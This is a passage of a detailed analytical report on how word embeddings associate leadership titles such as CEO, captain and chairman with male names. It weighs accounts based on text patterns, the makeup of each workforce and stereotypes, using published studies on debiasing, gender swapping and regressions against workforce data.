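| captain | Male Names | Sports |
| chief, governor | Male Names | War and Violence |
| mayor, bishop | Male Names | – |
| boss, manager, coach | – | Sports |
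| leader | Adventure and Music | War and Violence |
| minister | – | War and Violence |
| president, executive, director | – | – |

Caliskan and colleagues list leadership among the themes of the male groups, along with engineering, sports, violence, religion and big tech, but none of the eleven groups is labelled "leadership". The word "leadership" is in War and Violence, "authority" is in God and Religion, and "command" is in a group about engineering and electronics, where it presumably means an instruction to a computer.

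Captain, chief and governor changed groups depending on whether they were capitalised, which fits the general split between capitalised and lower-case words in this embedding. Chairman stayed in Male Names either way. It is one of only two lower-case words among the 163 in that group, and the other is "actor". Something places chairman close enough to names to outweigh its similarity to other lower-case words, which is not true of any other title in the table.

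### How common a male lean is

The male lean that Caliskan and colleagues found in most common words weakens as rarer words enter the count:

| Most frequent words | Male-leaning in GloVe | Male-leaning in fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They interpret these figures as evidence of a "masculine default", meaning that English text on the internet is mostly about men. Some of the pattern may come from the measure instead. Valentini and colleagues used the same sixteen reference words in their experiment with shuffled text, but they trained on Wikipedia rather than this web text, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 93% or the 77% is an artefact.

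Caliskan and colleagues also suggest that the fastText figures are lower because women were better represented in 2017 than in 2014, when the GloVe text was collected. But the two embeddings also differ in training method, and among the 100,000 most frequent words the fastText share is slightly higher than the GloVe share.

Large leans are much rarer. Of the 10,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 1,187, or about one in eight, have a male association of at least 0.8. CEO is probably one of them, so its lean is more consistent than that of most common words. But sheep, beer, acres, Wood and 1500 also passed this test, and none of them has much to do with men. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak complain that many studies of bias in embeddings include no neutral words for comparison, and these examples show why they are needed.

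### The "corporate power" reading

Caliskan and colleagues separated the words by gender before grouping them, so the grouping shows only that CEO is closer to men's names than to other male-leaning words. They suggest that corporate power explains this, which is possible but unlikely given the other words in the group.

The group includes "mayor", "governor" and "bishop", whose holders have power outside corporations. It also includes "Sir", "Duke" and "Mr", and "Mr" confers no power. English writers put all of these words directly before names, which would explain the group without reference to power. "Actor" is in the group too, and few people would take that as evidence of a special link between men's names and power in the film industry.

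The group contains fewer words about companies than one would expect if corporate power held it together. Boss and manager are in Sports, with coach, penalty and stadium. Executive, director, corporation and management are in no group, but "his" and "brother" are missing too, so a word's absence is weak evidence.

Caliskan and colleagues collected 965 words that lie close to the names of large technology firms such as Amazon, Apple and IBM. In GloVe, half of these words had a male association of at least 0.2, while 24% had a female association of that size. Their figures for the 10,000 most frequent words of every kind are almost the same, at 50% and 23%. The vocabulary of big technology firms is thus about as male as the common vocabulary of the web, although Caliskan and colleagues present the result as a bias in the language of an influential industry.

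The female groups fit their reading better. The words grouped with women's names include actress, singer, Lady, Miss, Ms and Mommy, but not chief or governor. The only titles of authority in all eleven female groups are queen and princess, which are female by definition, and perhaps Coordinator. The male groups contain at least ten titles that have no gender by definition: captain, CEO, chief, governor, mayor, boss, manager, coach, leader and minister.

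Among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words with a large lean, 66% lean male. If titles were like other such words, all ten would lean male roughly 2% of the time. With Coordinator counted as an eleventh title, at least ten of the eleven would do so roughly 7% of the time. The result is less surprising than these figures suggest, because titles share many neighbours and do not lean independently, and because the choice of which words count as titles came after the lists were known. Still, this one-sidedness is the best evidence in the study that words for authority lean male as a class. It comes from the association scores and does not depend on k-means. The pattern covers mayors, coaches and ministers as much as chief executives, so "corporate" is too narrow a description.

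### Ratings of dominance

Caliskan and colleagues also looked for a link between gender and power across the whole vocabulary. They used a lexicon of about 20,000 words that people had rated for dominance, meaning how much a word suggests control rather than submission. According to *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020), the highest-rated words are powerful, leadership, success and govern, and the lowest are weak, frail, empty and penniless. The ratings are relevant to leadership because they mainly capture power over others.

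Male association and dominance had a correlation of 0.20 in GloVe and 0.07 in fastText. (These appear as −0.20 and −0.07 in the study, where positive values mean female association.) With nearly 20,000 words, even a correlation of 0.07 is about ten times its standard error, so both figures are highly significant. But they account for only 4% and 0.5% of the variation in rank. Someone who knew only whether a word's dominance was above or below the median could correctly guess whether its male association was above or below the median about 56% of the time in GloVe and 52% in fastText, compared with 50% by chance.

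Among words with a large lean in either direction, the correlation rises to 0.28 in GloVe but reaches only 0.09 in fastText. Even the higher correlation could hold if titles with more authority leaned no more male than titles with less, because it is measured across thousands of words, most of which have nothing to do with jobs.

The male lean of "boss" could be one instance of a broader association between men and action. The evidence from static embeddings is mixed. In fastText, 613 of the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words are verbs, against 482 of the female-leaning ones. In GloVe, the female-leaning words include more verbs (769 against 594) and more adverbs (133 against 45). *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* reports a clearer pattern in 12 newer models, where verbs lean 0.29 standard deviations more male than nouns, and adverbs 0.33. It raises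 the possibility that stereotypes about agency run much deeper than people's image of a leader.

### What happens when grouping comes first

Chaloner and Maldonado, like Baker Gillis, grouped the entire vocabulary before they considered gender. They used k-means to form 3,000 groups in each of the Google News, Twitter and biomedical embeddings and 100 in GAP, then listed the most male and most female words in each group. One Google News group consists of basketball players of both sexes. The sport put their names in the same group, and gender only orders them within it, from Luke Schenscher at the male end to Lisa Leslie at the female end.

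The same method could fairly test a job title. If CEO fell into a group of business people of both sexes, we could see how far towards the male end it lay. Chaloner and Maldonado print 14 of their groups as examples, and none contains CEO, chairman, captain or boss.

Their word groups also have problems. One GAP group consists largely of words ending in "-ed", such as "resulted", "played" and "named", and includes the name "Jared". They trained that embedding with fastText, so the group probably reflects spelling more than meaning. They also found a significant difference between the male and female words in every group, with average effect sizes between 1.67 and 1.89. But they had picked the most male and most female words to begin with, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. They acknowledge that the lists mix harmless associations, such as people's names, with harmful ones.

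When Swinger and colleagues grouped first names alone, the groups differed sharply by gender, age and ethnicity, so grouping first does not always bring men and women together. They also asked crowd workers to match words to groups of names according to society's stereotypes, with about eight groups to choose from on average. The workers' most common choice matched the program's for 72% of the associations in word2vec and 80% in fastText, but only 48% in GloVe, the method that produced the grouping of CEO with Michael and Richard. That is well above chance, but it means that about half of the strongest links between names and words in GloVe did not match the stereotype the workers chose most often.

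## Why leadership titles end up near male names

Naming habits, mixed meanings and spelling could each place a leadership title near men's names, and each should affect the vectors differently. It helps to know first how much of an association was already in the text and how much training added.

### From counts to vectors

GloVe fits the product of two vectors to the logarithm of a count. The usual version of word2vec builds no table of counts, but it does something similar. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, start from an earlier proof that its training fits the product of word w's vector and neighbour x's vector to

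PMI(w, x) − log k, where PMI(w, x) = log [ P(w, x) / (P(w) P(x)) ]

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if writers scattered them at random. The number k is a training setting, and it cancels out when one compares "he" with "she":

PMI(w, he) − PMI(w, she) = log [ P(w | he) / P(w | she) ]

Suppose CEO makes up 3 in every 100,000 neighbours of "he" and 1 in every 100,000 neighbours of "she". The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. The ratio doesn't depend on how often each pronoun appears in English text, because each figure is a share of that pronoun's own neighbours. Valentini and colleagues' count-based score uses the same kind of ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a word's projection on the he–she line equals this logarithm times a constant, as long as the word's vector keeps its original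 length and the vectors reproduce the counts exactly.

In practice the vectors cannot reproduce the counts exactly, because each word's few hundred numbers must summarize many thousands of counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the discrepancy in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as he–she and man–woman. Positive numbers in the table indicate a male lean. The last three rows give the average size of the lean, regardless of direction.

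| | Expected from the counts | Found in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other common words, drawn at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training left the random words about as gendered as they were in the text, but it nearly doubled the average gender lean of the stereotyped words and more than doubled that of words like "king". "Architect" went from slightly female in the counts to male in the vectors.

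Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to shared neighbours. A word that appears near male-leaning words can pick up a stronger male lean than is justified by how often it appears with "he".

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than it looks in the table. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated with another word2vec embedding, so the list over-represents words that this kind of training places far from the middle. Chairman is probably among the 164 words gendered by definition, since crowd workers accepted the pairing of chairwoman and chairman as appropriate. The published examples do not include CEO, captain or boss.

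### Titles beside names

English writers put titles before names ("Chairman John Smith") and after them ("John Smith, chairman of the board"). Both habits give titles and names shared neighbours, and should also make their vectors more similar directly. Under the assumptions Ethayarajh and colleagues make, the vector that represents a word as a neighbour of other words is a rescaled copy of its ordinary vector, so words that often appear side by side end up with similar vectors.

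If leadership titles end up near names because people write them beside names, other words written there should end up near names too, even if they have little else in common. They do in the 2022 study by Caliskan and colleagues, where the group of men's names also contains "Jr.", "Mr." and the initial "W.", while "Ms." is among the women's names. "Mr." and "Ms." both come before a name, so position seems to bring a title close to names, and the gender of the people who bear it seems to determine which names.

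Capitalisation provides a further test, because writers capitalise "Captain" before a name and mostly write "the captain" elsewhere. If the title is near men's names because writers put it before them, the capitalised form should fall among those names and the lower-case form should not, which is what happens. The test is weaker because capitalised and lower-case words generally separate anyway, but "Captain" could have fallen into a different capitalised group, such as the one with "Navy", "Military" and "Crew".

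A title's subject matter can outweigh its position next to a name. "King" and "Prince" often stand before names, but they are in a group about adventure and music, and "Pope" is in one about religion. "Spokesman" regularly accompanies a name in news reports, much as "chairman" does, but it is grouped with words such as "troops" and "officers". The capitals in "CEO" are not evidence of its position, because writers capitalise the abbreviation wherever it appears.

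A more direct test would delete every name that appears next to a title and retrain the embedding. If CEO then moved away from the names but stayed closer to "he" than to "she", the habit of writing titles next to names would explain why CEO sits near names, but not why it sits closer to "he".

### Writers mention the exception

The habit of marking exceptions, as in "male nurse" or "female CEO", pulls leadership titles towards female words, so it cannot cause their male lean. Each use of "female CEO" moves "CEO" a little closer to "female", one of the eight female reference words in the 2022 study, yet "CEO" still passed the threshold for male association. If marking affects the score at all, the score understates how male the title's other contexts are.

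Phrases like "woman doctor" may explain why doctor and architect both lean slightly female when one counts only how often they occur near gendered words. In the vectors, which also reflect shared neighbours, doctor is closer to neutral and architect leans male. One could check whether such phrases affect a leadership title by scoring it again without "male", "female", "man" and "woman" among the reference words. If its male lean grew, these phrases had been offsetting part of it.

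A separate word for women can make a title's vector more male, even if the number of women in the post stays the same. When a woman chairs a board, some writers call her a "chairwoman", and that sentence adds nothing to the vector for "chairman". The two lower-case words among the men's names in the 2022 study, "chairman" and "actor", both have a female counterpart. Two words are too few to prove the point, and "spokesman" has a counterpart too. "CEO" and "captain" have none in ordinary use, so their male lean needs another explanation.

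### One vector for several kinds of captain

"Captain" can mean the leader of a ship, a company of soldiers or a football team, but a static embedding combines all these uses into one vector. Suppose a newspaper archive uses the word 1,000 times. In 800 uses the captain is an athlete, with "he" nearby 400 times and "she" 40 times. In the other 200, "he" is nearby 60 times and "she" 30 times. The ratio is 10 to 1 in sport and 2 to 1 elsewhere, but the vector reflects the total of 460 to 70, or about 6.6 to 1. If the newspaper expanded its sports coverage, the vector would move closer to male words without any change in who commands ships.

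*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) lists the 500 most male words in the news embedding, excluding those gendered by definition. The top five are "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the list also includes "teammates" and "knee surgery". A word that appears alongside these in sports coverage will lean male, whatever writers believe about authority.

The sporting sense of "boss" and the military sense of "chief" cause the same problem, and "chief" also occurs in "chief executive" and "police chief". Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate a word's senses without the original text. A researcher who had the text could label each use of "captain" by its sense before training. If the ship's captain sense still leaned male, that would be better evidence about command than the present score. Labeling would not help much with "CEO",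 which has hardly any sense outside business.

### The "man" in chairman

fastText uses the spelling of "chairman" to compute its vector, because it builds word vectors partly from short sequences of letters. word2vec does not use spelling, as *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) points out, and neither does GloVe, which treats each word as an indivisible unit. Spelling therefore cannot directly explain why GloVe vectors for "chairman" fall among men's names. It can still have an indirect effect by encouraging writers to choose "chairwoman" or "chair" for a woman.

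Many languages mark gender in far more words than English does. Spanish gives every noun a grammatical gender, including nouns for things such as water, and often has two forms of an occupation, such as *abogado* and *abogada* for male and female lawyers. A simple test would find that *abogado* leans male, partly because the word is grammatically masculine. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of grammar from gender bias in fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia.

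They collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and looked for the direction that best separates them, d_g. It predicted the grammatical gender of nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. They also found the usual gender direction, d, from pairs like *hombre* and *mujer* (man and woman). The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlap but are not the same. Subtracting the overlap leaves a direction for gender as a matter of meaning:

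d_s = d − (d · d_g) d_g

Most of the Spanish nouns for things lay near zero on this direction, as they should, but the feminine forms of occupations lay further towards the female end than the masculine forms lay towards the male end. The masculine *abogado* was also closer than the feminine *abogada* to the English word "lawyer". The difference between masculine and feminine forms was statistically significant in Spanish and in French.

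This is probably because the masculine form also refers to mixed groups and people in general, which weakens its link with men, while the feminine form refers only to women. If "chairman" and "chairwoman" worked the same way, "chairwoman" would lean strongly female, while "chairman" would lean only mildly male because it is also used for women. "CEO" has no separate masculine and feminine forms, unlike the Spanish words, so its male lean must come from the words around it.

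### Taking documents out of the text

Changing the training text is a more direct way to learn what word vectors depend on than comparing words. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked which articles contribute most to a gender association. They used 20 years of *New York Times* articles and a WEAT that compares science words with arts words. The GloVe vectors associated men with science, with an effect size of 1.14.

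Retraining the embedding once for every article would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimated the effect of removing each one. GloVe's table of counts is a sum over documents, so they could subtract one document's counts. They then held the neighbour vectors and the constants fixed, so that each word's new vector depended only on its own row of counts and could be approximated in a single correction step. They only had to correct the words in the test. To check the method, they removed whole sets of articles and retrained. The predicted and actual changes correlated closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every set-up.

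Removing the 10,000 articles the method picked out, less than 1% of the total, cut the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. In GloVe, removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Removing randomly chosen sets of articles had almost no effect.

These small percentages do not mean that a handful of articles created the association. The method picks articles on one side only, so it removes many of a newspaper's articles about men in science and keeps those about women in science. The test result is also easy to change through the rarest words in the test. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest in their lists, and many of the most influential articles contained one or the other. "Chairman" is common in newspapers, so its vector should be harder to shift.

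The articles that strengthened the link between men and science were mostly reports of male scientists' work, including obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. An article about the obstacles women face in astronomy was among those that weakened it. Most of the influential articles were about particular people, and they could affect the vectors without making general claims about what men or women are good at. Business pages contain similar material, such as notices of appointments and obituaries of chairmen. These reports may account for much of the male lean of corporate titles, which would favour the composition account. Editors could still introduce a stereotype when they judge whose career deserves an obituary.

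Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words alongside gendered ones. So an article can shift the position of "CEO" without containing the word, for example by using "he" near "merger" and "shareholders".

### Swapping the genders

Another experiment changes the gender of the people in the training documents. In its simplest form, the program copies the text, swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the copy, and trains on both versions. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) identifies a problem with first names. A sentence about a powerful executive called Tom becomes ungrammatical if "he" changes to "she" but the name stays the same. An earlier version of the method therefore left such sentences unchanged, so the copy repeated the link between "he" and "executive".

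Their solution was to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired each man's name with a woman's name that was about as common and as strongly gendered. They also swapped each document with a probability of one half instead of duplicating the text. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes the method as widely adopted.

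The table shows WEAT effect sizes for word2vec vectors trained on Gigaword, a large collection of news text. A positive value means the first subject is associated with men. Both kinds of swapping change about half the documents.

| | Mathematics against art | Science against arts | Career against family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Gendered words swapped, with exceptions for named people | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
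| Gendered words and first names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

Swapping names changed the results of the first two tests a lot, though less on Wikipedia, where mathematics fell from 1.64 to 1.05 and science only from 1.51 to 1.37. The effect in the career-family test, the one closest to leadership, barely changed without the names and remained large with them.

That last result is odd, because men's and women's names should appear in much the same contexts after a perfect swap. Imperfect matching of names may explain part of it. The men's names in this test include Mike, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill, which are often nicknames, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that official records do not cover nicknames well. If "Bill" is much more common in news text than in the records, it will be paired with a woman's name that is too rare to balance it.

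They also sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words of the original embedding into clusters with k-means and scored how well the clusters matched gender, with 1 for a perfect match. The original embedding scored close to 1. Swapping names and gendered words lowered the score to 0.42 on Gigaword and 0.61 on Wikipedia, well below the result of any method that left names alone. A method that alters the finished vectors lowered the score much less when given the same list of names, so the length of the list does not explain the drop.

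The drop is smaller than it sounds. If the two clusters are equal in size and the errors are evenly spread, a score of 0.61 means that about 92% of the words are still in the cluster for their gender, and a score of 0.42 means that about 86% are. A separate program trained to guess the original gender of words from their vectors was still right 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia.

The experiment shows that names carry a substantial part of the gender information, which supports the idea that titles get their male lean partly from the people named beside them. It does not show whether the title's position beside names matters more than how many of the people holding it are men. Changing "Captain John Smith" to "Captain Mary Smith" keeps the title in place but adds a woman to the captains, so the text-pattern and composition accounts both predict a weaker male lean. The stereotype account also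 predicts this, because Mary receives any description the writer had given John.

The earlier method's list of word pairs matches "manager" with "manageress", so it turns a sentence about a man who is a manager into one about a woman who is a manageress. This swap never moves "manager" closer to "she". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that it preserves a male reading of a word that has become neutral.

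### Removing the gender direction

One can also leave the text alone and edit the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract from each neutral word its component along the gender direction g, then restore its length to one:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

They call this step neutralising. A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that every neutral word is equally close to both. After these steps, crowd workers judged 6% of the embedding's top analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%, and its scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed. Captain and boss count as neutral, so they lose their lean towards male names, but chairman keeps it because it is on the list of words that are gendered by definition.

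Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a version of this subtraction is equivalent to training on text in which the neutral words occur equally often with both members of each chosen pair. The guarantee covers only those pairs, so a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" can still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman" if the difference between the vectors for those last two words points in another direction.

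Gonen and Goldberg tested what remains after the subtraction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words of the news embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition, and used k-means to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched gender for 99.9% of the words before the subtraction and 92.5% after it. The figure was 85.6% for a variant of GloVe designed to confine gender to one number in each vector, which users then discard. "Nurse" was no longer closer to words for women, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". "Captain" is one of their examples of a word that still groups with others associated with the same gender.

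Based on this, they also proposed measuring the share of a word's nearest neighbours that leaned male in the original embedding. For occupations in the news embedding, this share correlated with the words' original lean at 0.747 before the subtraction and 0.606 after it.

Simple arithmetic shows why most neighbours stay put. Bolukbasi and colleagues define the part of the similarity between two words that is due to gender as

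β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] / (w · v)

where w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors without their gender components. Suppose "captain" and "rookie" have a cosine of 0.40 and gender components of 0.25 and 0.30. Without those components their cosine is about 0.35, so β is about 12%, and the words remain close. Gender can account for much more when two words have little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it explained 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

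Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the method hides gender bias and leaves most of it in place. Their clusters could also reflect differences in topic. Many of the most male words come from sport, while the most female include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and a program could separate these fairly well by topic alone. The swapping experiment gives this explanation some support, since its clusters still largely matched gender after gender was swapped in half the documents. But the swap did weaken the clusters, so topic is probably not the whole explanation.

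K-means groups CEO with names like Michael and Richard, but the gender direction is only one of the 300 dimensions it compares. Setting CEO's component along that direction to zero would probably leave the title near the same names, because the vectors would still reflect the surnames, verbs of speaking and business vocabulary that appear around both the title and the names. The grouping is therefore weak evidence of how male the title is. A program that matches people to jobs using the edited vectors could also still favour Michael for a post as CEO, even though the title would be equally close to "he" and "she".

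## Comparisons with who holds the jobs and with what people believe

Swapping names in the training text cannot distinguish the composition account from the stereotype account, because both predict the same result. Researchers need information from outside the text to do that, and have used official figures for the share of women in each job and ratings of how masculine or feminine people consider the job.

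### Scores and women's share of a job

The best-known evidence for the composition account comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who used SC-WEAT to score 50 occupation words in the GloVe embedding of web text. They compared the scores with the share of women in each occupation in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2015. Words for occupations with a larger share of women tended to lean more female, with a correlation of 0.90. A straight line therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.81).

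They made the same comparison for first names that both men and women have, such as Jamie, Kelly and Taylor. A name's gender lean correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. Few people hold beliefs about which gender should have these names, so this is good evidence that an embedding can reflect how many men and women actually have them.

The 50 occupations include manager, supervisor, administrator and officer, but not CEO, chairman, captain or boss. They also include plumber and electrician, which are mostly held by men, and receptionist and hairdresser, which are mostly held by women. Including such jobs makes a high correlation easier to get. Gender balance would vary much less across a list of senior posts, since men hold most of them.

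Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated the comparison with British figures, using 62 occupations from the Office for National Statistics and GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports. The correlation was 0.57, although the paper gives 53% elsewhere. Garg and colleagues found an r² of 0.499 in Google News, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71. In their preprint, they also tried two GloVe embeddings and got much weaker results.

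| Study | Vectors | Workforce figures | Correlation | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan | GloVe, web text | US, 50 occupations | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Garg and colleagues, journal version | word2vec, Google News | US | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sutton and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and news | UK, 62 occupations | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, web text | US | 0.36 | 0.13 |
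| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Wikipedia and news | US | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The first and fourth rows both use GloVe vectors trained on web text and American workforce figures, yet one r² is about six times the other. The studies used different occupations, reference words and scores, and none tested which of these differences matters most. Women's share of an occupation predicts the gender lean of its word in every case, but how well it does so depends heavily on the researchers' choices.

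### One word for many jobs

The comparison is difficult partly because official statistics describe categories of work, while an embedding has vectors for words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations they could not shorten. Shortening leadership titles loses considerable detail. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) reports that women were 77.2% of full-time medical and health services managers in the United States in 2025, and 63.4% of education and child care administrators. The word "manager" covers both someone who runs a hospital department and someone who runs a football club, but the football manager is in the news far more often.

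The word "secretary" can be a poor match for the job category it is compared with. Women hold most secretarial jobs, yet "secretary" is among the most male-leaning occupation words in the study by Sutton and colleagues. In the Google News embedding, it is also among the ten words that lean more male than women's share of the job predicts. This is probably because news reports and encyclopedias often mention secretaries of state and of defence, and a static embedding uses the same vector for these officials and for office secretaries.

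Sutton and colleagues also list manager, executive, director and coach among the most male occupations, and supervisor among the most female. Supervisors have authority over other people too, so this counts against the idea that authority alone makes a word lean male. In the preprint by Garg and colleagues, "supervisor" is also among the ten most female occupations in four of the nine embeddings, each of which covers one decade. Those lists are noisy, however. The one for 1910 includes bailiff, porter and clergy, which were not typically women's jobs at the time, and Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words.

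### Jobs that women and men hold equally

Adding the same amount of male association to every word would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation does not show that the word for a job with equal numbers of women and men has no gender lean. To support the composition account, the line through the points must also pass close to zero where the workforce is evenly split.

In the Google News embedding, occupations split evenly between men and women lean only slightly towards male words. The journal version by Garg and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.021 towards men, which excludes zero, whereas the preprint reported no measurable lean. For professional occupations alone, the interval runs from 0 to 0.026 towards men. In the decade-by-decade book embeddings, evenly split jobs lean male throughout. A small shift could come from the measure itself if the male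 and female reference words are scattered to different degrees.

Women and men each make up about half of humanity, but *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports a similar male lean in the collective concept "person", whose vectors are closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman". The result held in three studies and three replications. Population figures cannot explain it, but the makeup of the text could, if people write more about men than about women. The tendency of common words to lean male could also explain it.

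### Headcount and ratings in the same regression

Jobs with a larger share of women are usually also seen as more female, so embeddings that correlate strongly with one measure may still reflect the other. Garg and colleagues therefore compared the embeddings with both. For beliefs, they used ratings from crowd workers whom Bolukbasi and colleagues had recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether occupations were stereotypically male or female. The preprint lists 44 occupations that had a rating, a workforce figure and a usable vector.

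A joint regression looks for the numbers a, b and c that make this formula fit the 44 jobs as closely as possible:

score = a + b × (women's share) + c × (stereotype rating)

The number b measures how much the score differs between jobs that people rate the same but that have different shares of women. The number c measures how much it differs between jobs that have the same share of women but different ratings. If embeddings reflected only who holds the jobs, c should be close to zero, and if they reflected only what people believe about the jobs, b should be close to zero.

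In the journal version, the ratings alone accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the embedding scores, and women's share alone accounted for 45.2%. (The preprint has 66% and 41%.) With both in the formula, the ratings remained highly significant in the preprint (p < 0.00001), but women's share was not significant (p > 0.2). Garg and colleagues concluded that the embedding was closer to human stereotypes than to actual participation in the jobs.

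The main text of the journal version leaves out the joint regression and compares residuals instead, meaning the amounts by which predictions miss. It predicts each job's embedding score from women's share of the workers, then does the same for people's rating of the job. Suppose that 40% of the workers in some job are women, and that its word leans more male and people rate it as more masculine than is usual for a job with that share. Both residuals then point towards men. If the two residuals point the same way in job after job, they correlate, and the embedding must share something with the ratings that women's share does not explain. The correlation was 0.65 in the preprint and 0.811 in the journal version.

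The joint regression and the leftovers are not independent pieces of evidence. The correlation between the leftovers is significant exactly when c is, because both measure what the ratings add once women's share is known. The same correlation also gives the r² of the joint regression:

r²(both) = r²(share) + (1 − r²(share)) × (correlation of leftovers)²

With the preprint's figures, this is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.65², or about 0.66. The ratings alone also gave 0.66, so women's share added nothing. With the journal's figures, it is 0.452 + 0.548 × 0.811², or about 0.81, compared with 0.655 for the ratings alone. Women's share would then explain another 16% of the variation, which is far too much to be chance with 44 jobs.

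If the journal's three figures describe the same jobs, women's share of each job and the stereotype ratings both matter. That would contradict the preprint's more striking claim that women's share adds nothing once the ratings are taken into account. One of the journal's figures may also be wrong, because together they imply a correlation between women's share and the ratings of either 0.38 or 0.96, while the preprint's figures imply a more believable correlation of about 0.8. The safest conclusion is that the ratings predict something that women's share does not, since this holds in both versions.

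### Why the ratings might win without a stereotype

Women's share of each job and people's beliefs about who does it have a correlation of about 0.8, so the two predictors agree for most of the 44 jobs. For example, most carpenters are men and most nurses are women, as people believe. Only the few jobs where the predictors differ can show which one better explains the embeddings, so a handful of unusual words could decide the result. The p-value above 0.2 for women's share is consistent with no effect, but also with a moderate effect that 44 jobs are too few to reveal when the predictors are so closely correlated.

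Errors in the workforce figures would also give the ratings more weight in a regression. Suppose the embedding reflects only the share of women among the workers mentioned in the text. The national share of women and a rater's impression of the job are both imperfect measures of that share. If their errors are unrelated, a regression weights each measure in inverse proportion to the variance of its error. If the official figure's error had five times the variance of the rating's, the official figure would get one fifth of the rating's weight, even though beliefs about fitness for the job play no part.

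Such errors are easy to find in the workforce comparison. The workforce figures were for 2015, while the news text came from a range of years. The researchers matched census categories to single words by hand, and counted chemists both as "chemist" and as "scientist". The ratings are less prone to such errors because the raters responded to the word "secretary" itself, with all its meanings, which the embedding similarly combines.

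The raters also grew up with the kind of text the embedding was trained on. Someone who has read hundreds of news stories about male architects may call architecture a man's job, and the same stories will have moved the vector for "architect" towards "he". The rater and the embedding would then agree because they share a source, and their agreement would not show that the rater's belief had shaped anybody's writing. Garg and colleagues add that American workers on Mechanical Turk may not represent the US population.

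The most serious limit for leadership is the list of occupations, since manager, administrator and judge are the only clear posts of authority among the 44. The stereotype account predicts that such words lean more male than headcount suggests. The preprint allows a rough check because it names the ten words in each direction that differ most from what headcount predicts. The ten that lean more male than expected are secretary, mechanic, musician, architect, janitor, carpenter, broker, geologist, accountant and economist. Apart from secretary, none suggests command. "Judge" is among the ten that lean more female than expected, and manager and administrator are in neither group. Garg and colleagues give good evidence that embeddings contain more than headcount, but little evidence that the extra part is related to authority.

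### Which chief executives to count

Estimates of the share of chief executives who are women vary with who is counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what work their members do, so its count includes the heads of small firms and other organisations that newspapers never mention. Women made up about three in ten of these chief executives in the early 2020s. The St. Louis Fed's *Employed full time* (2026), a table of the bureau's figures, lists 258,000 women working full time as salaried chief executives in 2006.

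The share is far lower among the largest companies. Women lead 55 companies, or 11%, in the 2026 Fortune 500, a ranking of US firms by revenue (Lake, 2026, *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026*). The count was also 55 a year earlier (Ajemian, 2025, *Women run 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2025*), so the 2026 figure ties the record. Fortune (2026) counts 34 women, or 6.8%, leading companies in its Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies.

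The choice matters more than these percentages suggest, because word vectors reflect the logarithm of a ratio. If writers mentioned male and female chief executives in proportion to their numbers, and used "he" for each man as often as "she" for each woman, how strongly CEO leans male should follow the logarithm of the number of men per woman in the job.

| Chief executives | Women | Men per woman | Natural logarithm |
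|---|---|---|---|
| All in the US, early 2020s | about 30% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Fortune 500, 2026 | 11% | 8.1 | 2.1 |
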